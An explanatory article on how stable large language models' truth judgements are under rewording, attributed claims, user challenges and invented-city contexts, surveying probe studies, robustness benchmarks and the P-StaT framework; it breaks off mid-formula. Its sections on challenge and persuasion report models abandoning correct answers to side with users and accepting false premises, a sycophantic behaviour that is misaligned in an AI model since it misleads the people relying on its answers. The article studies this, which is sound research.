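# Belief stability of large language models under semantic reframing

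## What does it mean for a language model to hold or withdraw a belief?

A large language model is a program that continues text, and many people now use them to look up facts. Belief stability is the degree to which a model keeps classifying a factual statement as true when the surrounding text changes but the facts do not. Researchers test it by asking a model about a statement, then asking again after a semantic reframing, which is a change to the wording, the premises or the assumed standard of truth.

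Suppose a model is asked whether the sentence "The city of Surat is located in India" is correct, and answers that it is true. The sentence is one of the true statements tested in *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025). The model is then asked the same question in a new session, this time after a hundred claims about invented cities, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". It no longer picks "true", although none of the claims bear on Surat. The Surat case is an illustration, but in the median model of the 21 tested, about half of the true city statements accepted at first were no longer judged true after such a list. These were open-weight models (anyone can download their parameters) with 3 to 72 billion parameters, released between February 2024 and March 2025. Newer and stronger models may behave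 differently.

Here, "belief" is a working label for a statement that a model, or an instrument reading its internals, classifies as true. The term implies nothing about whether the model is conscious. A belief context is the list placed before the question. A retraction occurs when a model classifies a true statement as true at baseline but as not true after the reframing.

### From text to activations

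A model splits its input into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. For an input x, it computes P(τ | x), the probability that token τ comes next, for every token τ in its vocabulary. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) gives the example "New Orleans is in", after which "Louisiana" should get a high probability and "banana" a low one. To produce longer text, the software picks a likely token, appends it to the input and runs the model again.

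Truth judgements also come from next-token probabilities. Dies and colleagues end their prompt with three lettered options (true, false, neither true nor false) and the words "The final answer is". They then compare the probabilities of the letters a, b and c as the next token and take the most probable one as the model's answer. Only "a" counts as classing the statement as true.

The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and revises that vector through a series of layers. Each layer adds information from earlier tokens to the vector, then passes the result through a small neural network. The vector for a token at a given layer is called an activation. Among the models in the Surat experiment, Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers and Qwen2.5-72B has 80.

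Developers set the model's parameters, or weights, in two phases. Pre-training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next in a passage, which produces a base model. Fine-tuning then turns the base model into a chat-tuned model, usually by having people rate alternative answers and adjusting the weights to make the preferred answers more likely. After that the weights normally stay fixed, and a prompt changes only the activations.

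A probe is a small classifier, separate from the model, that takes an activation as its input and never sees the text. Researchers fit it on statements whose truth they know. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, write the linear version as

g(h) = h · θ + β

where h is the activation, θ a learned vector of the same length and β a constant. In the simplest case a positive score means "true". The vector θ gives the truth direction: the further an activation lies along it, the higher the score. In a toy space of two dimensions, with θ = (1, −1) and β = 0, an activation of (3, 1) scores 2 and one of (1, 3) scores −2. Herrmann and Levinstein compare the exercise to inferring from a brain scan alone whether a person believes the claim they are thinking about.

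### Four things "belief" can refer to

Someone who says that a model believes Surat is in India may mean the answer it gives, the probability it assigns to that answer, what a probe reads from its activations, or the knowledge stored in its weights. These four things often don't match.

A count of changed answers can include trivial changes in probability and miss very large ones. If a, b and c have probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the model answers "true", and a belief context that shifts them to 0.37, 0.38 and 0.25 changes the answer. But if a falls from 0.98 to 0.40 while b rises only to 0.35 and c to 0.25, the answer is still "true".

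In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) give a worked example of the gap between outputs and activations. They asked Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google, which company produces the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but a BMW engine is also called B58. They scored six candidate answers in several ways, three of which appear below. "Verification" is the probability of the token "True" when the prompt asks whether the candidate is correct.

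| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Verification | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

Of the eight possible pairs of a correct and an incorrect candidate, generation probability ranks the correct one higher in three, verification in five, and the probe in all eight. Yet "Volvo Buses" never appeared in 1,000 sampled answers. Across about 1,700 questions and three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, Gekhman and colleagues found that the probe ranked answers better than the best output-based score by 40% on average, though by 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. The probe's highest score in the table is 0.465, however,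 so anyone who used it as a yes-or-no test with a cut-off of 0.5 would conclude that the model rejects all six answers.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad point out that people write the labels used to train a probe. The probe may therefore reflect the labelling as much as the model. For example, a person can label "The city of Bissau is in Congo" false by checking a map, but Bissau may never have appeared in the model's training data, in which case the model has no belief about it for the probe to detect. A middling score is also ambiguous by itself, since the model may be uncertain or the probe may be poor at telling true statements from false ones.

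Knowledge in the weights is the hardest of the four to observe. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) studies it through behaviour, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. In the paper's terms, a model "encodes" a fact if it can reproduce it in at least one prompt that closely resembles the source article, and "knows" the fact only if it correctly answers all four questions about it, two in each direction (for example, where Oasis played their first gig, and which band first played at the Boardwalk club). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts but, without intermediate reasoning, failed to recall 25–33%. A wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing.

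In the Surat case, the invented cities cannot have erased anything from the model's weights, because reading a prompt does not change the weights. Removing the list restores the original answer if the procedure is deterministic. The model therefore kept its stored knowledge, but it is still unclear whether the list changed only the answer or the activations too.

### When an internal state deserves the name

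If a probe separates true statements from false ones, what it finds may count as belief-like. Herrmann and Levinstein set four conditions for this, and each can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy requires the readings to be mostly right on questions where the model should have learned the answer, since true beliefs should help explain why models perform well. Accuracy alone is not enough. The probes Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell published in 2023 scored well on this measure, but when Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had found something that correlated with truth in the original data but not in the negated sentences.

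Coherence covers logic and meaning. A method for measuring a model's beliefs should give the same reading for "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup", give opposite readings for a statement and its negation, and extend to compound sentences. Researchers can test this without knowing the facts, but too many properties other than truth also pass, such as "most Westerners believe this", which is roughly as coherent as "this is true".

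Uniformity requires that one decoding method work across subjects, from city locations to the sizes of numbers. The evidence Herrmann and Levinstein cite on this point is mildly unfavourable, because Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found different truth directions for affirmative and negated statements about cities.

The use criterion requires the model to draw on the representation when it produces output. An experimenter can test this by shifting the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, then asking the model what to take out in the rain. If it now recommends a newspaper over an umbrella, the representation had some influence on its output.

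All four conditions concern a model at one moment. Herrmann and Levinstein considered a possible fifth, stability over time, but left it open, partly because philosophers disagree about whether rationality requires it and partly because probing methods were immature. They suggested that some beliefs should perhaps not change when a prompt adds new information, an idea they connected to the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb's stability theory. The Surat case concerns this fifth condition.

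*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a prevalent view that language models differ so fundamentally from people that it is misguided to attribute any human property, including belief, to them. In a well-known argument for this view, the AI researcher Murray Shanahan wrote in 2022 that a bare language model does not really know anything because "all it does, at a fundamental level, is sequence prediction". Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this conclusion relies on inferring how a system works from what its training rewarded. Natural selection rewarded reproduction, but humans still came to track the truth in some domains because doing so helped them reproduce. A model might likewise track the truth because doing so helps it predict text. This reply shows only that belief-like states are possible, and they accept that models may turn out to have none. The dispute continues,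 and *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) also criticises the debunking arguments against attributing such properties to models.

Measurement does not have to wait for an answer. A retraction compares two outputs, or two probe readings, and someone who denies that models believe anything can count retractions as well as anyone else. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, take the same attitude and ask only whether the concept predicts anything. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas (kidney-disease screening, the deduction game Werewolf and forecasts of social-science experiments), with 16 prompts per case. They then tried to explain all 16 responses with a single number z between 0 and 1, the inferred degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision j their equation is

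logit Pr(yes) = α_j + β_j · logit(z), with β_j > 0

where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). For the most capable models, a z inferred from some responses ranked the others correctly in roughly 80–95% of comparisons, against 50% for chance. Weaker models did much worse. Smolin and Wilder say openly that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that this is belief.

Their equation also shows how an answer can change while the belief stays the same. The model is equally likely to say yes or no when logit(z) = −α_j / β_j. With β_j = 2, moving α_j from 0 to −2 raises that threshold from 0.50 to about 0.73, and a model whose z remains at 0.65 goes from mostly yes to mostly no. Smolin and Wilder observed such shifts in weaker models, which often needed a higher z to act when the prompt presented the same decision as a bet. A list of invented cities might similarly make a model less likely to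 choose "true" without changing what it encodes about Surat. Answers alone cannot rule that out, which is a good reason to examine activations as well.

### Stable and correct

Four properties of an answer are easy to confuse. Accuracy means that the answer matches the facts. Confidence is the probability the model gives to its answer. Consistency means giving the same answer to prompts that mean the same thing. Stability means keeping the same answer after one controlled reframing, called a perturbation, and is always relative to that perturbation. The results below are made up for illustration.

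| Statement | In fact | Answer (probability) | After rewording | After invented-city claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surat is in India | true | true (0.97) | true | true |
| Mâcon is in France | true | true (0.95) | true | not true |
| Palembang is in the Dominican Republic | false | true (0.96) | true | true |
| Dharān is in Ecuador | false | not true (0.58) | true | not true |

This model is accurate on three of the four statements, consistent on three, and stable under the invented-city claims on three, but a different statement fails each time. Mâcon shows that a confident, correct and consistent answer can still change when the model is given those claims. The answer about Dharān is hesitant and changes with the wording, but the invented-city claims don't change it.

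The model's answer about Palembang, which is in Indonesia, is the stable error. Stability is defined without reference to accuracy, so a model that learned a mistake in training can repeat it under every reframing, and a context that corrected the mistake would make the model less stable but more accurate. Herrmann and Levinstein see finding systematic errors of this kind as one use of belief measurement. The retraction rate would not reveal them, because it divides retractions by the number of true statements classed as true at baseline. Here that gives one in two, and the Palembang error is left out of the calculation. A model that chose "true" for every statement under every prompt would have a retraction rate of zero.

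## Do models keep their answers when a question is reworded, attributed to someone or challenged?

Researchers more often test an answer by rewording the question, attributing a claim to someone, or challenging the model after it has answered than by using a list of invented cities. Each of these three changes goes further than the one before, and what should stay fixed is different for each.

| Reframing | Example | What ought to stay fixed |
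|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Is Surat an Indian city?" | The answer |
| Claim attributed to a speaker | "My brother believes Surat is in Nepal. Is Surat in India?" | The answer about Surat |
| Question about a speaker's belief | "I believe Surat is in Nepal. Do I believe Surat is in Nepal?" | The answer "yes", although the belief is false |
| Challenge | "Are you sure?", after a correct answer | The answer, unless the user gives a good reason to change it |

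### Paraphrase and format

*Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar et al., 2021) was an early test of rewording. It used 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations, such as "capital of", which links Paris to France, and measured how consistently a model completed the different patterns for one relation. It tested BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, which fill in a missing word instead of continuing a text. Consistency was generally low, and RoBERTa and ALBERT were no more consistent than BERT, although they beat it on other tasks. Further training with a new objective improved both consistency and the recall of correct facts.

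Later tests use chat-tuned models and check more carefully that the paraphrases ask the same thing. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, had GPT-4.1-mini paraphrase questions from two factual benchmarks (SimpleQA and TruthfulQA) and two mathematical ones (GSM8K and MATH-500). They threw out any paraphrase that shared 80% or more of its words with the original. They kept the rest only if GPT-4.1-mini judged that both versions asked for the same information and a smaller model found that each version entailed the other. Thirteen models then answered every version under deterministic decoding, so random token sampling could not explain why a model's answers differed.

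Suppose a model answers a question correctly in its original wording and in one of four paraphrases. The question counts as a success under ordinary accuracy and under "maximum capability", which requires only one correct answer among the five versions. It counts as a failure under "reliable capability", which requires all five answers to be correct. It also counts as a flip from correct to incorrect, because three of the five answers are wrong. The flip rate is the share of questions answered correctly in the original wording that have an incorrect majority answer, so it has the same form as the retraction rate.

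Average accuracy usually changed by no more than 5 percentage points across paraphrases, but the answers to individual questions changed far more. On TruthfulQA, GPT-3.5's accuracy was 52.3% with the original wording and 52.7% by majority vote, but the majority result differed from the original on 16.5% of the questions, with gains on some offsetting losses on others. At least two different results occurred for 31% of the questions. In the worst combination of model and benchmark, 47% of the questions had conflicting results.

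Some of these changes are less serious than they look because the model had no correct answer to withdraw. On the two factual benchmarks, an answer can be correct, incorrect or "not attempted", and a switch between any two counts as a mismatch. GPT-3.5's mismatch rate on SimpleQA was 21.8%, but it answered only 9.1% of the questions correctly in the original wording and 6.8% by majority vote. Even if it answered no question correctly both ways, switches into or out of "correct" could account for at most 15.9 points of the mismatch rate. The rest, at least 5.9 points, must be switches between giving a wrong answer and declining to answer.

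In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested two commercial frontier models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, as well as open-weight models. They altered the questions of six multiple-choice benchmarks in four ways: introducing typos and spacing errors, padding with stray characters, adding context such as a persona or an emotional phrase, and paraphrasing. The table shows the points of accuracy lost under the worst alteration of each kind, averaged over the benchmarks.

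| Model | Typos and spacing | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Typos hurt every model by a similar amount, whatever its size. Paraphrasing did little harm except to GPT-5, which Romanou and colleagues ran with minimal internal reasoning, so it might do better with more. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and they warn that a language model may make a question easier by using more standard language.

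These are averages again, so Romanou and colleagues also split the variance in correctness into two parts:

Var(Y) = V_item + V_prompt

Here Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. V_item is the variance between questions, and V_prompt is the average variance within a question as its wording changes. Take two questions, each asked in four wordings. If the model always gets the first right and the second wrong, the total variance is 0.25, all of it between questions. If it always gets the first right but gets the second right in only two of the four wordings, the total is 0.1875, with 0.0625 between questions and 0.125 within them, so two thirds of the variance comes from wording. For some of the models tested, the share was as high as half. These shares are upper bounds on the effect of wording, because each prompt was run only once and a model that samples its answers can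 change them even when the wording stays the same.

Tests with ordinary paraphrases can miss the wordings that make a model fail. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) describes a paraphrase generator trained to find such wordings, where a failure counts only if a judge finds the new wording equivalent to the old. Its developers trained it against Qwen2.5-3B, but its paraphrases also lowered the accuracy of larger models from other families. Stronger models made fewer errors on any single paraphrase but still failed on some of the worst ones. A model can therefore be stable under the rewordings users are likely to produce but not under ones chosen to make it fail, so a report that gives a single stability figure should state which kind of rewording was tested.

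These results depend on the paraphrases keeping their meaning. Faghih and colleagues showed people about 1,250 pairs, and the annotators agreed that the two questions had the same meaning in 92–98% of cases, depending on the benchmark. The remaining pairs could produce some of the flips, though the conclusions held under a stricter check with several judges. Brittlebench uses a looser standard, under which an alteration passes if the correct answer stays the same and no necessary information is lost. Of the judged cases, 99.8% passed. An added persona or emotional phrase can pass and still give the model something new to respond to.

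### The scoring objection

Some apparent instability comes from how researchers score answers. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that scoring methods account for much of the prompt sensitivity in earlier work. One common method compares the probabilities the model assigns to the answer options instead of using its written reply. If the model would begin its reply with "The answer is B", most of the probability for the next token falls on "The", and the method compares only what is left for A, B, C and D. Changing the prompt template can change the result of that comparison without changing the answer the model would have written. Another method searches the reply for a fixed string, so it misses correct answers that are worded differently.

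Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. They scored the answers by conventional methods and also had another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judge whether each reply matched the correct answer, given the question. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 9B ranged from 25% to 90% across templates when answers were scored by option probabilities, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was about half a point. Rankings of the four open-weight models also became more consistent, with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, where the conventional method already recognised equivalent expressions, the two methods gave almost the same result, as expected if the objection is correct.

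The case for stability is weaker for individual questions. Human annotators marked the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. Correctness never varied for 73% of the questions, which Hua and colleagues read as evidence that templates matter little. But at least one template changed the outcome for the other 27%, and for 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Twelve templates give an answer many chances to change, so these figures overstate the risk from any single rewording. They can also hide instability, since a model that gives different wrong answers to a question under all 12 templates still counts as perfectly consistent. On SimpleQA, annotators marked GPT-4.1-mini's answers and found 88% agreement. Most of that agreement probably comes from questions it got wrong every time, since it answered only 15.7% of SimpleQA questions correctly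 in Faghih and colleagues' sample.

Faghih and colleagues also found that answers to individual questions changed, even though they marked free-form factual answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted and treated equivalent numbers in mathematical answers as the same. They reworded the question, whereas Hua and colleagues kept the question and changed the instructions around it. The objection therefore holds for many of the large swings in average accuracy and model rankings, but it doesn't account for the changes in individual answers, which are what a retraction rate counts.

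Dies and colleagues also score answers by option probabilities in the Surat experiment. They keep the question and options the same with and without the invented cities, so a change of template can't explain any difference in the answers. But the most probable letter may still not match what the model would have written in a full reply.

Language models used as judges are also sensitive to wording. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two judges compared pairs of responses to ten questions under two equivalent instructions, with 20 trials each. The preferred response changed in 5 of the 20 combinations of judge and question. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that a search found no feature of the instructions, such as how they framed the judge's role, that reliably raised agreement between judges. *JudgeSense* (2026) notes that a judge can also disagree with itself on an identical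 prompt, so some disagreement under rewording is noise. Hua and colleagues' results are less vulnerable to these problems because their judge only had to compare a reply with a known correct answer. When they replaced Gemini with GPT-4o-mini as the judge on ARC-Challenge, Gemma's average accuracy stayed at 90.27%.

### Attributing the claim to someone

When a prompt mentions what somebody believes, whether the claim is true and whether the person believes it are separate questions. Mirac Suzgun, James Zou and colleagues tested 24 models on both with 13,000 questions, and Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) gives their main figures. In a typical example from *Belief in the Machine*, an online leaderboard for this kind of test, the user writes "I believe that cracking your knuckles will give you arthritis" and then asks whether they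 believe it. The right answer is yes, because the question is about the user's belief.

Models released from May 2024 onwards, beginning with GPT-4o, judged plain factual statements correctly about 91% of the time. But when users stated a belief as their own ("I believe that…"), the models were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge that the user held it if the belief was false than if it was true. They corrected the belief instead. When the false belief belonged to someone else ("Mary believes that…"), accuracy fell by only 1.6%. For older models, the drops were 38.6% for first-person beliefs and 15.5% for third-person beliefs.

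This is in a sense the opposite of a retraction, because the model keeps its answer about knuckles and arthritis even when the question is about what the user believes. A test that checked only whether models stick to the facts would score the correction as a success. The small effect for Mary suggests that newer models can attribute a false belief to someone, and that the errors come from how they respond to the user.

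Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, tested whether a speaker's false belief changes the model's own answer. They took 3,462 facts and expressed a false alternative to each in 19 ways. For example, they presented "London is the capital of France" as a command to remember it, a brother's belief, a rumour, a supposition, a claim from the World Factbook and a remark to a small child. They tested Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with between 1 and 30 billion parameters.

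After each false claim they asked two yes-or-no questions, one about the true answer (is Paris the capital?) and one about the false one (is London?). A model that says no and then yes has followed the context (C), and one that says yes and then no has followed its memory (M). The context-following rate is

CFR = C / (C + M)

and it covers only facts for which the model answered both questions correctly without the false claim. Asking both questions guards against a model that simply prefers to say "no". But a model that gives the same answer to both drops out of the calculation. If 30 answers follow the context, 30 follow memory and 40 are contradictory, the CFR is 50%, although the model gave a coherent, correct pair of answers in only 30% of cases.

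The wording of a claim consistently affected how persuasive it was. Averaged over the 16 models with enough usable answers, claims were most persuasive when phrased as child-directed speech, commands, formal language, appeals to authority, suppositions or emotional appeals. They were least persuasive as counterfactuals, reports of someone's belief, hedged claims or rhetorical questions. In the Llama and Gemma families, larger models followed the context less, while the chat-tuned Qwen3 models followed it at a high rate at every size. Chat tuning usually made models follow the context less, but the chat-tuned Qwen3-8B followed the false claim 18.1% more than its base version.

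Some of these changes are reasonable. If a user writes "Suppose London is the capital of France" and then asks whether London is the capital of France, "yes" may be the cooperative answer because the supposition changes the question. That answer need not mean the model has stopped believing that Paris is the capital. Reporting a brother's belief doesn't change the question, so it is encouraging that such reports had little effect. Most other studies present the user's opinion only with a plain "I think". *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) sets out 21 framings along eight dimensions, including how much is at stake, for studying sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user at the expense of accuracy.

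A question can also assume a false claim without stating it. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested this by changing a detail, such as who did something or when, in questions about recent US and Canadian news. Frontier models had answered over 90% of well-formed news questions correctly. GPT-5 answered 19.0% of the altered questions correctly, with daily results between 12% and 28%, and usually gave an answer that treated the false detail as true. This shows that GPT-5 often accepted a question's false assumption, but not that it abandoned something it knew, because the events were recent and it may have had no stored belief about them.

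The widest comparison of frontier models on attribution, *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (Liu and Ren, 2026), measures how models word their answers more than what they hold true. It puts 104 questions to eight models in five phrasings, including one that asks what experts generally hold and one that asks for the model's own position. Two language-model judges label each sentence of the reply as reporting (A) or taking a stance (B). Stance density is the share of these sentences that take a stance, n_B / (n_A + n_B).

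All eight models took more of a stance when asked for their own view. The increase ranged from 0.09 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 0.55 for Gemma 3 27B, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 0.54 and DeepSeek-V3.2 at 0.52. Liu and Ren consider this change desirable, since the user has asked for something different, but the direction of the view should stay the same. They measured agreement in direction across three phrasings with Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa ranged from 0.22 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 0.49 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

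Those low values are poor evidence that the models' beliefs change. Moving from a neutral reply to a positive one counts as disagreement. In one of the three phrasings, the user calls the answer clear-cut and asks whether the model agrees, so a model may deny that the answer is clear-cut without changing its view. Only 24 of the 104 items are settled factual questions, and Liu and Ren published no separate results for them.

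### Challenge and persuasion

In a challenge test, a user disputes an earlier answer that the model can still see. The simplest challenge is "Are you sure?". *Certainty robustness* (2026) tests three frontier models with this challenge after each of 200 questions.

| Model | Correct at first | Correct answers lost | Wrong answers corrected | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 2 | 7 | 174 |
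| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 9 | 10 | 132 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 72 | 6 | 67 |

Gemini lost 1.2% of its initially correct answers, Claude lost 6.9% and GPT-5.2 lost 54%. GPT-5.2 and Claude started with almost the same accuracy, so initial accuracy cannot explain the gap between them. Claude's total number of correct answers rose by only one, but 19 of its answers changed in correctness.

In *Firm or Fickle?*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2025) asked six models from 2024 700 multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, common sense and popular misconceptions, and challenged their answers over eight rounds. They wrote eight kinds of follow-up, including "Are you sure?", an insult, an appeal to what most people think, a claim of expertise, and a reply in which the user pretends to agree but names a wrong answer. One experiment repeated a single follow-up eight times, and the other used all eight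 in varying order.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest initial accuracy, 85% against 78% for GPT-4o, but over the follow-up rounds with mixed messages, GPT-4o averaged 71% and Claude 63%. Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B averaged 42% over those rounds. A recovered answer offsets a lost one in these averages, so they are not retraction rates.

Li and colleagues also compute a position-weighted score that reflects when a model answers incorrectly. The score is the sum of s_i · γ^i over the rounds, where s_i is 1 if the answer in round i is correct and 0 otherwise, and γ is 0.45. Over four rounds, a model that is wrong only in the third scores 1 + 0.45 + 0 + 0.09 = 1.54, and one that is wrong only in the second scores 1 + 0 + 0.20 + 0.09 = 1.29. Plain accuracy would be 75% for both. Because γ is below one half, a wrong answer in one round always lowers the score more than wrong answers in all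 later rounds combined. That may suit medical advice, where a user might act on the first reply, but the weighting reflects a judgment about which errors matter most, and the score is weak evidence of how firmly the model holds its answer.

Arguments are a stronger test than expressions of doubt. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, gave six models 1,236 yes-or-no questions about general facts (BoolQ), medical research (PubMedQA) and whether a text is hateful (LatentHatred). They kept only questions that GPT-4o answered with at least 95% confidence. GPT-4o then wrote messages arguing for the wrong answer using repetition, logic, credibility or emotion, and each model received up to four turns of these messages.

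After each turn, the researchers asked the question again separately and read the answer from the probability of the first token. They left this check out of the conversation so that it could not influence later turns. The check matters because a model may reject an argument in its reply but still change its answer, or concede in its reply but keep its answer. An admission that an earlier answer was wrong therefore measures something different from a changed answer, although some papers call both "retraction".

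Huang and colleagues define robustness as 100 minus the percentage of questions on which a model changed a right answer to a wrong one within four turns. The scores below are for arguments with no added tactics.

| Model | General facts | Medical research | Hateful text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.0 | 42.9 | 88.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 57.9 | 28.8 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 60.7 | 17.2 | 19.6 |
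| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.3 | 12.7 | 7.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 8.9 | 4.7 | 45.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.3 | 1.5 | 4.7 |

The score's denominator includes every question, even those the model got wrong at the start, which can only raise the score. A model that first answered 60% correctly and then abandoned all of those answers would still score 40. The low scores are therefore real failures, but some of the differences between models may reflect how many questions each got right at the start.

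Larger models were not reliably more robust. Qwen 2.5 72B was slightly more robust than the 7B version on general facts but much less robust in the other two domains. Du and colleagues found that larger Llama and Gemma models followed false claims less, but they used single statements, whereas Huang and colleagues used sustained argument, and the two studies tested mostly different models. The effect of persuasion tactics also varied by model. A note giving the persuader authority lowered Llama 3.3 70B's robustness on general facts from 45.3 to 31.6 but raised Mistral 7B's from 8.9 to 27.4. None of the six models is frontier-scale, and Huang and colleagues leave open whether the pattern persists in larger ones.

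Asking the models to state their confidence along with each answer made things worse in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and domain. Li and colleagues instead calculated GPT-4o's confidence from its token probabilities and inserted the figure into the conversation, and its average accuracy under pressure rose from 71% to 75%. Giving a model a confidence figure may help where asking it to produce one does not, but this is only a guess because the models and questions also differed.

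A plain one-sentence instruction in the prompt had a much larger effect. On questions where models had earlier given way, Huang and colleagues told the models to maintain correct answers in the face of persuasive arguments. Robustness scores rose from 60.1 to 95.0 for GPT-4o-mini, from 35.7 to 72.1 for Mistral 7B and from 13.1 to 39.2 for Llama 3.3 70B. The instruction adds no knowledge about medicine or history, so much of what these tests measure must be a policy about when to defer to the user. The robustness score counts only changes from right to wrong, so it doesn't show whether the instruction also makes a model reject valid corrections.

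Social pressure is hard to separate from evidence in such tests. "Are you sure?" contains no argument, but people may ask it more often when an answer is wrong. If a model's answer has probability p of being right, and users challenge wrong answers k times as often as right ones, the probability after a challenge is

p / (p + k(1 − p))

With p = 0.9 and k = 3, the probability that the answer is right is 0.75, so the model should be less confident but keep its answer. The answer would be more likely wrong than right only if k were above 9. GPT-5.2 initially answered 66.5% of the questions correctly. If it couldn't tell which of its answers were right, a k of about 2 would be enough to justify doubt. In practice, it abandoned 72 of its 133 correct answers and corrected only 6 of its 67 wrong ones.

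All eight of Li and colleagues' follow-ups express at least some doubt about the model's answer, and several add rudeness, claims of expertise or a rival answer. A neutral request to answer again would help to show how many answers change without a challenge. A model that changes its answer after a challenge might be deferring to the user, treating the challenge as information, or choosing again between options it never clearly preferred. In the Surat experiment, nobody disputes the model's answer, so deference to a user who disagrees cannot explain the change.

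## How is a matched reframing test built?

The Surat experiment belongs to a framework called P-StaT (Perturbation Stability of Truth). The researchers start counting claims about fictional or invented things as true, both in the text a model reads and in the labels a probe learns from. They then check whether statements about the real world still get the same verdicts. Dies and colleagues ran the 2026 version on 12 chat-tuned and 9 base models, including two Llama models with further training on medical text.

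### The statements

P-StaT covers three domains, and each has fixed sentence templates:

- City Locations: "The city of X is (not) located in Y."
- Medical Indications: "X is (not) indicated for the treatment of Y."
- Word Definitions: "X is (not) Y", "X is (not) a type of Y" or "X is (not) a synonym of Y."

Besides True and False statements, each domain has Neither statements, which are neither true nor false of the real world. Fictional statements concern things from known fiction that probably appeared in a model's training data, such as Quahog, the town in the television series *Family Guy*. Synthetic statements use machine-generated names that probably did not appear there. The two synthetic sets, TF and Fi, differ in how their names are spelled. The table gives the number of statements of each type except Synthetic (Fi), counting affirmative and negated sentences together.

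| Type | Example | Cities | Medicine | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | The city of Mâcon is located in France | 2,768 | 2,961 | 2,520 |
| False | The city of Dharān is located in Ecuador | 2,732 | 2,942 | 2,480 |
| Synthetic (TF) | The city of Staakess is located in Marbate | 1,752 | 1,000 | 3,500 |
| Fictional | The city of Quahog is located in Rhode Island | about 700 | about 800 | about 2,450 |

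The Fictional counts are estimates based on the dataset sizes in an earlier, 16-model version of the study, assuming those sizes include the random vectors described below.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad built the True, False and Synthetic (TF) sets. For the cities, they took the 700 most populous in the GeoNames database and a random 700 from the other places with at least 30,000 people. The drugs come from DrugBank and the definitions from WordsAPI, a dictionary.

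The medical labels are the least reliable. For each drug, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad kept only the first sentence of DrugBank's description of its uses, and two language-processing models picked out the diseases in it. They made false statements by pairing each drug with a disease that shared no words with that list, so a use that DrugBank mentions only in a later sentence could end up in a "False" statement. Some of the True statements are also debatable. For example, "PR-104 is indicated for the treatment of tumors" is labeled True, but PR-104 is an experimental drug, so it is reasonable for a model not to call the sentence true.

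For the Fictional set, Dies and colleagues collected cities from books, films, comics and games, and drugs and diseases from fan encyclopedias and a spoof medical guide. They took the words from Roald Dahl's Gobblefunk and two constructed languages, Dothraki (*Game of Thrones*) and Na'vi (*Avatar*). They removed terms that also exist in the real world and recorded whether each claim is true within its story. For example, "Quahog is located in Rhode Island" is canonically true and its negation is canonically false.

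### Inventing a name

The invented names come from a Markov chain, a procedure that picks each piece of a word according to the piece before it. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad cut real names into overlapping groups of letters and counted how often group j follows group i:

T(j | i) = count(i → j) / Σₓ count(i → x)

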